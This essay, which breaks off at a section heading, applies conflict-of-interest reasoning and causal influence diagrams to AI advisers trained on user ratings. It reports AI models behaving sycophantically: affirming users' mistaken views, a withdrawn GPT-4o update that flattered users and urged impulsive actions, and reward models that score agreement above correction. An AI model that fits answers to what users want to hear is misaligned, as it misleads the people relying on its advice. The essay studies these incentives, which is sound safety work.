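# Causal influence diagrams and conflicts of interest: checking the incentives of an AI adviser

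## What does checking an adviser's interests tell someone who cannot check the advice?

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that someone's judgment about what they ought to serve, such as a patient's health, could be influenced by something else they stand to gain, such as money. People often look for such conflicts when deciding how far to trust an adviser. AI safety researchers use a newer, more technical tool called a causal influence diagram. It is a graph with separate nodes for an agent's decisions, the score that training pushes the agent to increase, and everything else relevant to those two. From the graph, researchers can work out what the agent gains, under that score, by responding to a fact or by influencing it.

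Both tools apply when someone relies on advice from a person or an AI model without being able to check it fully. The listener can ask who pays a human expert, and the closest question for a model is what its training rewarded. Whether asking about training is as useful as asking about pay depends on what asking about pay achieves among humans, which philosophers, lawyers and medical researchers have written a good deal about.

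### The novice and the two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice must decide which of two people to believe when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. Another expert could test their claims against what he already knows, but the novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts enough to use. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts must be blind. Goldman thought this conclusion hasty, and compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

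Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might serve the same purpose with experts. Novices can follow the arguments, and although they cannot judge most of the premises, they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. They can count how many other experts take each side. They can find out how people qualified to rate the two experts have assessed them, including through degrees and accreditations. They can look for interests and biases that might distort either expert's claims. Finally, they can consult track records, because anyone can check a prediction such as the date of an eclipse when the day comes, even if only an astronomer could assess it beforehand.

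Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these sources of evidence, but information about interests is often easier to get. His rule for using it is cautious. If a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in the rival, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice is justified in trusting the rival more. The rule compares the experts because the novice has to decide which one to believe, and they cannot both be right. Often both experts in a dispute have compromising interests, and then only a real difference between those interests helps the novice choose.

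An expert with a stake may lie, but Goldman puts more weight on distortion by experts who are sincere. A witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has an economic reason to testify strongly in the present case, since future work depends on it, and may come to believe every word. A listener who looks only for signs of dishonesty, such as evasiveness or a guilty manner, will find none in an expert who is sincerely mistaken in a way that benefits them. A listener who knows about the stake has reason to be cautious whether the expert is lying or sincerely mistaken.

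Biases are hardest for a novice to detect when a whole field shares them. Goldman describes fields that leave out certain viewpoints and so fail to gather or appreciate some of the relevant evidence. He also describes research communities that habitually overstate their findings to outsiders because their funding depends on it. Comparing two experts does not reveal a shared bias, because both lean the same way. Counting how many experts agree and checking credentials also fail, because the other experts and the people who award the credentials belong to the same field.

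### What counts as a conflict of interest

Many writers on medicine use a definition of conflict of interest that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson proposed in 1993 and that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body within the National Academies, adapted in a 2009 report. According to the report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a conflict exists when a professional's circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their judgement or actions regarding a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's work should serve, such as the welfare of patients, the integrity of research or the quality of teaching. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though the report's committee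 did not think it necessarily more corrupting than the others. Most secondary interests are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it has influenced anyone. Finding one is, in the committee's words, "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Professionals often take offence anyway. Some ask others to consider their motives and reputation, but the committee answers that outsiders usually cannot establish motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. Others ask people to judge the decision itself and ignore the finances. But many of the people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and those who can may only manage it after the damage has occurred. Patients who could assess a prescription, for example, would have much less need to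 know who paid for their doctor to attend a conference. The concept of a conflict of interest is needed because people affected by a decision are often in the novice's position and cannot assess it themselves.

Conflicts of interest vary in severity, which the National Academies measure by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the person has. Shares in a small biotechnology company, whose price may depend on one clinical trial, are more likely to sway someone than an occasional speaking fee. A trial's chief investigator, who makes many hard-to-observe choices about which patients to admit and how to classify their side effects, has more room to be swayed than a laboratory technician. Monetary value is an imperfect guide, since small gifts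 can also shift decisions without the recipient noticing. The seriousness of the harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and how far the professional has to answer to independent reviewers. A guideline that sets the treatment of millions of patients has a wide reach even if its author's stake is modest.

In law, according to Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), a person has a conflict of interest when they have an obligation to serve some party or perform some role, and also have incentives, or loyalties to someone else, that encourage them to breach it. A doctor who sells the drugs she prescribes has a financial conflict. A doctor who enrols her own patient in a trial she is running has divided loyalties, because a trial exists to produce knowledge and may not be the best treatment for that patient. If nobody has such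 an obligation, people's interests may still conflict, but this does not count as a conflict of interest.

Rodwin objects that Thompson's wording blurs these two sorts together, omits loyalty, and reduces a clash between duty and temptation to a contest between two interests. He also thinks the word "undue" invites argument over whether influence has really occurred, which the legal rule doesn't require anyone to settle. The 2009 version is less open to that complaint because it refers to a risk, whereas Thompson's original referred to judgment that "tends to be" unduly influenced. Rodwin worries most about how others have used the definition. Because it allows any secondary interest to count, writers have classed career ambition, rivalry, attachment to a hypothesis and membership of a school of thought as conflicts of interest. He argues that if every source of bias is a conflict, efforts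 to control the ones that regulators can control will dissipate.

Rodwin is probably right about regulators, but the duty matters less to a listener. A car salesman owes the buyer no loyalty, so on Rodwin's account he may have no conflict of interest, yet any sensible buyer discounts his praise of the car. A scientist's devotion to her own theory is likewise a reason for caution, even though no one could sensibly forbid it. Because people expect loyalty from a doctor, they are less wary of her than of a salesman, and a hidden stake misleads them more. The broader definition is therefore better for deciding how much to believe, and the legal one for deciding whom to hold to account.

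### How much interests distort

The best evidence on the size of the risk from a conflict of interest comes from medicine, because published studies usually name their funders and other researchers can compare the results. Goldman cites one such comparison, which Friedberg and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1999. Among economic analyses of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. These analyses ask whether a drug is worth what it costs, so the figures do not carry over directly to trials of whether a drug works. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation. If companies pay mainly for studies of products they expect to do well, their studies will come out favourably even when everyone judges honestly.

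*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covers medical devices as well as drugs. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They found no more of the usual methodological faults in the industry studies, which were better at blinding, that is, at keeping participants or investigators from knowing who received which treatment. But the conclusions of industry studies agreed with their own results less often. A reader could therefore learn something from the sponsor's name that a standard check of the methods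 would have missed.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed much of the innocent explanation by comparing trials of the same drugs. Different sponsors often test the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other, and Oostrom found that a drug looks substantially more effective when its own manufacturer pays for the trial. According to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, and in one of the three with other funding. Differences in dosage, length and patients explained little of the effect. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, explained more of it. This bias can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate and no one has lied or deceived themselves about any particular trial. Oostrom suggests that registering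 trials in advance may help.

A later review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), pooled research covering 2,725 trials. It examined how large the reported effects were, whereas Cochrane's main figures concern how often studies came out favourably. Overall, it found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and effect size. The reviewers then separated research on commercial funding as such from research on the risk of funder influence. Commercial funding as such made no clear difference, but trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerated effects by 12% on average (3% to 21%). The reviewers had planned this split beforehand but still call for confirmation. If this result holds up, knowing whether the sponsor influenced the design, analysis or reporting is much more informative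 than knowing whether it paid, which fits the National Academies' emphasis on discretion.

Results from single fields vary, though less than they first appear to. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 trials in hand surgery and found no significant association between funding and favourable results. But only 32 of the trials had industry funding, and 46.9% of those had a favourable primary outcome, against 37.3% of the trials with no funding. The ratio, about 1.26, is almost exactly Cochrane's average, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026), a review of research on meat and health, found a much stronger association. After adjustment for study design and quality, papers with industry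 ties had 16 times the odds of a favourable conclusion (7.5 to 35.8). Odds ratios are well above ratios of frequency when an outcome is common, so this does not mean 16 times as often, but the gap is still very wide.

Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, disputes that these patterns amount to bias. He points out that Cochrane's own methods reserve the word for a systematic error with an identified mechanism and a demonstrated effect, and argues that industry funding has neither. He would drop the idea of a "funding bias" and examine sponsored research case by case. This is a reasonable point about classification, but a listener does not need to know the mechanism if sponsorship is associated with error in a known direction. Oostrom's matched pairs are fairly good evidence that it is.

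Roig-Loscertales is more convincing when he argues against mechanical corrections. He describes a proposal by the philosopher Miriam Solomon to divide the effects that sponsored trials report by a fixed factor. If a company's trial found its drug three times as likely as a placebo to relieve pain, and the odds ratio for industry bias were 2.05, the corrected figure would be 3 / 2.05 = 1.46. But Lundh and colleagues pooled how often studies came out favourably. They could not pool the size of the effects, and an effect should not be divided by a ratio of frequencies. A single factor would also penalise a trial whose sponsor stayed out of the research as heavily as one that the sponsor designed and wrote up.

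### How far to discount

Bayes' rule gives a sounder method. It multiplies the odds that a listener gave a claim beforehand by a likelihood ratio: the probability that the expert would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would make it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks a drug as likely to work as not, a prior probability of 0.5. The figures in this example are invented. A disinterested expert says "works" with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. On hearing "works", the listener's probability that the drug works becomes

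(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

An expert with a stake in the drug says "works" with probability 0.98 if it works and 0.7 if it does not. The same words from this expert give

(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.49 / 0.84 ≈ 0.58.

The endorsement still counts for something, but the likelihood ratio has dropped from 4.5 to 1.4.

| Expert | Probability that the drug works after "works" | Probability that the drug works after "does not work" |
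|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Conflicted | 0.58 | 0.06 |

An unfavourable verdict, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the conflicted expert. The conflicted expert says "does not work" with probability 0.02 if the drug works and 0.3 if it does not, so the listener's probability that the drug works falls to 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06. After the same verdict from the disinterested expert, it falls to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. Someone who stands to gain from a drug and rejects it anyway has very probably seen something wrong with it. But on these figures the conflicted expert rejects the drug only 16% of the time, compared with 45% for the disinterested expert.

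So a listener should not always side with the disinterested expert. Suppose both experts give a verdict, and the verdicts are independent given whether the drug works. If the disinterested expert rejects the drug and the conflicted one praises it, the probability that it works is about 0.15. If the disinterested expert praises it and the conflicted one rejects it, the probability is about 0.23, and the listener should side with the conflicted expert, who is speaking against their own interest. Competence also matters. If a disinterested but poorly informed expert says "works" with probability 0.6 when the drug works and 0.5 when it does not, hearing "works" from them raises the listener's probability only to 0.55, less than hearing it from the conflicted expert would.

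Consulting more experts can make up for a conflict of interest only if each one adds evidence. Goldman proves in his Bayesian treatment of agreement that a second expert's assent does this only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. On the invented figures, five conflicted experts judging independently would outweigh one disinterested expert, but four would not (1.4 to the fifth power is about 5.4, and to the fourth about 3.8). If all five repeat the sponsor's summary, they provide no more evidence than one.

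The discount depends heavily on the figure of 0.7, which the sponsorship studies can help to estimate. The invented conflicted expert says "works" about 1.5 times as often as the disinterested one, compared with Cochrane's average of 1.27. An expert who matched that average, and still endorsed 98% of the drugs that work, would endorse about 42% of those that do not, and an endorsement would then raise the listener's probability to 0.70. This calculation treats the whole of Cochrane's gap as distortion, so it probably discounts too much for a typical sponsor and too little for one that controls the write-up, but it still gives a rough estimate of how much to discount. The philosophers Levy and Guerrero doubt that novices can use such evidence well, and experiments on disclosure have tested what listeners do with it.

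The same arithmetic applies to an AI adviser. A likelihood ratio depends only on how often the adviser gives an answer when it is true and when it is false. Training that rewarded pleasing answers could raise the second rate just as a consulting fee does, even though a model has no salary or career to protect. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems that qualify as authorities work without social or economic pressures, and so may lack conflicts of interest that are common among human experts. But Lange would also have users withhold deference from a system when there is evidence of systematic bias. To know where to look for that evidence, users would need to know what besides the truth influences the model's answers.

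## How does a causal influence diagram show what a model's answers will depend on?

Models are often sycophantic, meaning that they fit their answers to what the user already thinks or wants to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the queries involved deception or illegality. A researcher can use a causal influence diagram to work out when training rewards such answers, by tracing which facts the highest-scoring answers would depend on.

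In an invented example, a user shows a model a plan and asks whether it is sound. The model answers "sound" or "unsound", and the user rates the answer. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely.

### The parts of the diagram

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict how machine learning systems trained on a given objective would behave. In their version, every arrow stands for a direct causal effect.

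The diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the model chooses, which in the example is its answer, D. A utility node stands for the training objective, the score that training pushes the model to increase. In the example, this is the user's rating, U. Chance nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes, stand for everything else. In the example, these are whether the plan is sound, S, and whether the user likes it, O. The arrows may not form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

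An arrow into the decision node is an information link, which means the variable's value is available to the model when it answers. In the example, the model has information about both whether the plan is sound and whether the user likes it, so the graph contains S → D and O → D. The rating depends on all three other variables, so the graph also contains S → U, O → U and D → U.

The graph records which variables affect which, without recording how much. For that, a researcher adds a structural function to every node except the decision. This is a rule that gives the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a random term, which covers whatever the diagram leaves out. Suppose the plan is sound with probability 0.4 and the user likes it with probability 0.8, whether or not it is sound. The rating is

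U = 0.1 + 0.6 × [D agrees with O] + 0.2 × [D is correct about S],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

The decision gets its function last, in the form of a policy, a rule that maps what the model observes to what it answers. Once a researcher has chosen a policy, they can calculate the expected rating. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected rating. In the example the user's opinion matches the truth with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so two simple policies earn

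always agreeing: 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.788

always telling the truth: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.564.

Always agreeing earns more than any other policy. If the opinion matches the truth, the same answer earns both bonuses. If they conflict, agreeing earns 0.7 and telling the truth earns 0.3.

The last idea the method needs is an intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the functions for all other variables unchanged. Its effects travel only forwards along the arrows. Changing the user's opinion can change the model's answer, but not whether the plan is sound. If the model's policy is always to agree with the user, reversing the user's opinion always reverses the answer, while intervening on the plan's soundness never does.

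### Which observations can matter

A model may observe many variables that are of no use to it. Researchers can often identify them from the graph alone, using a test called d-separation. The test determines whether observing one variable could give the model any information about another, given what it has already observed. Information can travel along a path against the arrows as well as with them, because an effect is evidence of its cause. Whether information gets past a variable in the middle of the path depends on which way the arrows point there.

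In a chain, A → B → C, information passes through B unless the model observes B. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat. The system cannot observe physical activity, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count. Once the system has the step count, the estimate adds no information about the person's activity. The same rule holds for a fork, A ← B → C, where B is a common cause of A and C.

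A collider, A → B ← C, works the other way round, passing information between A and C only if the model knows B or something that B affects. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm, and normally neither is evidence about the other. But once you know the alarm has gone off, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them has a block somewhere. They are then independent, given what the model knows, whatever numbers the researcher puts into the graph. An observation X is nonrequisite if

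X ⊥ U<sub>D</sub> | (Pa<sub>D</sub> ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", U<sub>D</sub> is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect, and Pa<sub>D</sub> is the set of observations. In words, once the model knows its decision and everything else it observes, X can tell it nothing more about its score. Any other observation is requisite. The step count is requisite and the estimate of walking distance is not. In the plan example both observations are requisite, because each has its own arrow to the rating.

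Value of information extends the idea to facts that the model does not observe. It is the highest expected score the model can get with an information link from the fact, minus the highest it can get without one. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. The player's best expected score is 1 after seeing the coin and 0.5 otherwise, so the value of information is 0.5.

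In the plan example, a model whose only input was whether the plan was sound would do best by always answering "sound", because most users like their plans. It would earn 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.66. Adding the user's opinion as an input raises this to 0.788, so the opinion is worth 0.128. Information about whether the plan is sound adds nothing, because a model whose only input was the opinion could agree with it and still earn 0.788.

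### Response incentives

Value of information concerns what a model would gain by knowing. A listener who wants to know what the answers depend on needs a different concept, the response incentive. Under the definition that Everitt and colleagues give, a policy responds to a variable if there is at least one case in which an intervention on the variable changes the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. (Value of control and instrumental control incentives are the matching concepts for what a model gains by influencing a variable.)

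To check a graph for response incentives, a researcher first deletes the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the graph's minimal reduction. If a directed path still leads from a variable to the decision, the graph admits a response incentive on that variable, meaning that some choice of structural functions would produce one.

A model can have a response incentive on a variable it doesn't observe. Everitt and colleagues describe an imaginary university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and so their grade. Gender affects neither. The link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite, so the researcher deletes it. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the graph admits a response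 incentive on race although the model never sees anyone's race. Withholding applicants' high schools from the model removes the incentive.

Race has no value of information when the school is an input to the model, because race would add nothing useful to the information the school already provides. A check for value of information would therefore have missed that the model's predictions depend on race. Similarly, an adviser's answers may depend on an opinion the user never states, if the user's choice of words reveals it.

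An opinion can also reach the model by more than one route. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with and without a user profile placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement (agreement where the context called for correction or resistance) by about 7 percentage points. Suppose a message and a profile both reveal the same opinion. One optimal policy could use the message and ignore the profile, while another did the reverse. Neither source alone would then have a response incentive. Under Carey's extension of the definition to sets of variables, the pair would have one, because every optimal policy would respond to the pair.

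### Why the graph alone shows only what is possible

Everitt and colleagues prove that their graphical test for response incentives is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness means that when the test rules out an incentive, no choice of numbers for that graph can produce one. This holds because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. If removing the links from those observations to the decision leaves no path from a variable to the decision, changing that variable cannot affect what this policy does, so not every optimal policy responds to the variable.

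The test is complete, meaning that it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove this by showing that for any graph in which a path remains, they can construct a set of numbers under which every optimal policy must respond.

Completeness does not mean that every incentive the test leaves open is really there. The graph of the plan example admits response incentives on both soundness and opinion, but with the numbers given above only opinion has one. Other bonuses give other results:

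| Bonus for agreeing | Bonus for being correct | Optimal policy | Variable with a response incentive | Does the graph admit one on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Always agree | Opinion | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Several, including always agreeing and always telling the truth | Neither | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Always tell the truth | Soundness | Yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | Always tell the truth | Soundness | No |

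The first three rows have the same graph, although the best policy changes from flattery to honesty. When the bonuses are equal, always agreeing and always telling the truth are both optimal. Always agreeing ignores the plan's soundness and always telling the truth ignores the user's opinion, so neither variable has a response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues accept that results based on a graph's structure cannot show how strong an incentive is. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues also note that the graph gives only a yes-or-no answer, and they hope for a finer analysis. A correct graph is therefore much more informative when it rules out an incentive than when it allows one. Developers are well placed to draw the graph correctly because many of its arrows follow from how they designed the system and its objective, while outsiders may not know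 the objective.

### A grader who does not know the user's opinion

One possible remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to replace the user with an independent grader who does not know the user's opinion and gives 0.1 plus 0.2 for a correct answer. This removes the arrow O → U, but two paths still connect the opinion to the rating. The path O → D → U is blocked because the decision is known. The path O → D ← S → U is open at the decision, which is a collider, but blocked at the plan's soundness, a fork whose value is available to the model. The opinion is therefore nonrequisite and can have no response incentive, whatever the numbers are, as long as the graph is accurate. With the numbers used here, telling the truth earns 0.3, compared with 0.188 for always agreeing.

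Hiding the opinion from the model is a worse remedy if the user still does the rating. Without the link O → D, the answer cannot respond to the opinion, so there is no response incentive on it. But the best policy is then to call every plan sound, which earns 0.66, compared with 0.564 for telling the truth. Those answers would be worthless to the user, so anyone checking an adviser should also confirm that its answers respond to the truth.

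### When the user's opinion is evidence

So far the model's input has included whether the plan is sound, which real advisers seldom know for certain. Suppose we replace that information with a piece of evidence, E, that is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the user knows something about the matter and likes 95% of sound plans but only 70% of unsound ones, which is still 80% of all plans. The grader is not given the user's opinion and rewards only correct answers.

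The opinion is now requisite again. It has no arrow to the rating, but the path O ← S → U is open, because the model no longer knows whether the plan is sound. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is sound in each of the four cases the model can face:

| Evidence | User's opinion | Probability that the plan is sound | Best answer for accuracy | Best answer for the user's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
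| Favourable | Likes the plan | 0.68 | Sound | Sound |
| Favourable | Dislikes the plan | 0.21 | Unsound | Unsound |
| Unfavourable | Likes the plan | 0.28 | Unsound | Sound |
| Unfavourable | Dislikes the plan | 0.05 | Unsound | Unsound |

The model is right 74% of the time when it takes the user's opinion into account, and would be right 70% of the time if it ignored it. The improvement comes entirely from users who dislike their plans. Users like most unsound plans too, so liking a plan is weak evidence that it is sound, but disliking one is much stronger evidence that it is unsound. An expert with a stake in a drug is most believable when rejecting it for the same reason.

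The last column shows the best answers under the original rule, which gave 0.6 for agreeing. A model trained on that rule would be right only 56% of the time. The two columns differ in only one row, which covers about 41% of cases. Both describe policies that respond to the user's opinion, and in both situations the opinion has a response incentive. So we can't tell flattery from a sensible use of evidence just by finding a response incentive on the user's opinion.

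The two cases differ in the path that makes the opinion requisite. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the opinion would still be worth knowing if the model already knew the truth. For the grader who rewards only accuracy, it would be worth nothing, because it is connected to the rating only through the plan's soundness. For the user who rewards agreement, it was worth 0.128 in the original example, where the model did know the truth.

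In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to discrimination. They imagine two universities whose admissions decisions both depend on which department an applicant has chosen. The first wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the second wants to skew its intake by gender and uses the choice of department as a stand-in for it. Although both use the same observation, only the second could gain from knowing applicants' gender.

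### Where the conflict of interest appears

The parts of a conflict of interest have fairly close counterparts in the diagram. In the example, the primary interest is a correct answer about whether the plan is sound. The secondary interest is the user's approval, which enters the diagram through the arrow from the user's opinion to the rating. Judgment corresponds to the policy, because the policy determines how the answer depends on each observation.

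The nearest equivalent of a conflict of interest is a graph that admits a response incentive on the user's opinion because of the arrow that rewards agreement. A researcher can find this without examining the trained model, just as an institution can find a conflict of interest without establishing a doctor's motives. With numbers, the researcher can also calculate how much lower the expected rating is for a truthful policy. In the original example, the difference is 0.788 − 0.564 = 0.224. The size of this difference bears on how likely undue influence is. How much harm that influence could do depends on what people use the advice for, which the rating may not reflect at all.

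The diagram does not show which interest is primary. In the plan example, soundness and opinion have the same arrows, so someone has to decide which of them the answer should follow. Someone also has to judge when influence is "undue", because the user's opinion can legitimately affect the answer when the user knows something the model does not.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous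 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

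In the diagram, a thumbs-up is a rating by someone who knows the user's opinion, because the user gives it. OpenAI's explanation resembles a move up the first three rows of the table of bonuses. The best policy can switch from honesty to agreement without any change to the arrows, once the balance between two rewards passes a threshold. This may partly explain why changes that looked harmless individually caused trouble together. However, the explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company gave no weights for the signals, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

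The tests before release had a related weakness. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It tried the update on a small number of users and judged it by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval cannot be expected to reveal that a model has learned to seek approval.

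### How strongly ratings favour agreement

The size of the problem depends on how much real graders reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between answers from AI models. An automated grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. For each dataset, the researchers subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on answers), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries.

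These figures are modest, and in many of the comparisons the user was right and deserved agreement. But the results behind the averages vary widely. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect represented by the arrow from opinion to rating can therefore be strong, weak or even reversed, depending on who grades the answers and what instructions they receive.

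Developers usually train a reward model on such judgments and use its scores in place of people's. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested several public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

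Shapira and colleagues also derive how far a given reward gap shifts behaviour, which is what the graph leaves out. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the probability of a reply y to a message x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>βr(x, y)</sup>,

where π<sub>base</sub> is the model before training, r is the reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards and away from the original model. In the plan example, agreeing with a mistaken user earns 0.4 more than correcting them, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>0.4β</sup>. If the original model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time and β were 5, the trained model would agree about 65% of the time. Sycophancy can therefore increase a great deal even in a model that is far from optimal.

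Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a message also judges the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture, although the collections also differ in other ways. Even an independent judge only partly resembles the grader in the plan example, because a judge who reads the user's message usually learns the user's opinion from it and may still reward agreement out of kindness.

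### Testing whether answers respond to the user's opinion

A test of whether a trained model responds to the user's opinion should change the opinion and keep everything else the same. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) came close to this with 106 models and 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Some prompts asked neutrally whether one option was the better choice, while others first said that the user had settled on it. Parikh tested both options in each decision so that a model's own preference between them would cancel out. Stating the user's preference raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models.

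This is good evidence that the answers respond to the user's opinion, but weaker evidence of flattery. Half of the decisions were matters of taste, such as naming a cat, where the user's liking for an option is a good reason to think it better. The effect also depended on the wording. When the user asked for confirmation by ending the sentence with "right?", agreement was 7 points lower on average than with the neutral question, and it fell sharply in many newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option. A single node for "the user's opinion" is therefore too coarse to describe these models, and testing only one phrasing could have led to the opposite conclusion about the same model.

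*BASIL* (2025) objects to tests that count changed answers, because a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may also contain valid evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, addressed this with factual questions that four recent models had already answered correctly, which roughly matches the case of a model that knows the truth. They added a statement in favour of a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. This suggests that they treat the user's opinion partly as evidence. But they also followed the user more often than a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim, which looks more like deference to the user.

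It may be difficult to reduce the flattery without also making models respond less to evidence. In a further comparison, which included questions the models had first answered wrongly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructing models to be less sycophantic also made them less likely to accept corrections from credible sources.

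In some trials, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent factual grader would see their answers, but this made little difference to how often the models followed the user's mistake. The incentive in the diagram comes from the grader who scores answers during training, and a sentence in a prompt cannot change how that grader scored them. The result is therefore consistent with the plan example, where a grader who did not know the user's opinion removed the incentive. A model that had learned to agree might keep agreeing whoever was reading. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with graders who know the users' opinions and one with graders who do not, and compare how often each copy repeats a user's mistakes.

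## When does a model gain by changing what its user believes or wants?

Training can reward a model for changing its users' opinions as well as for flattering the ones they already hold, for example if users give higher ratings to answers that make them feel certain. Causal influence diagrams have two concepts for analysing this. A variable has value of control if the model could score higher by setting it. It has an instrumental control incentive if the model's answer can change the model's score through that variable.

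### What a model would change if it could

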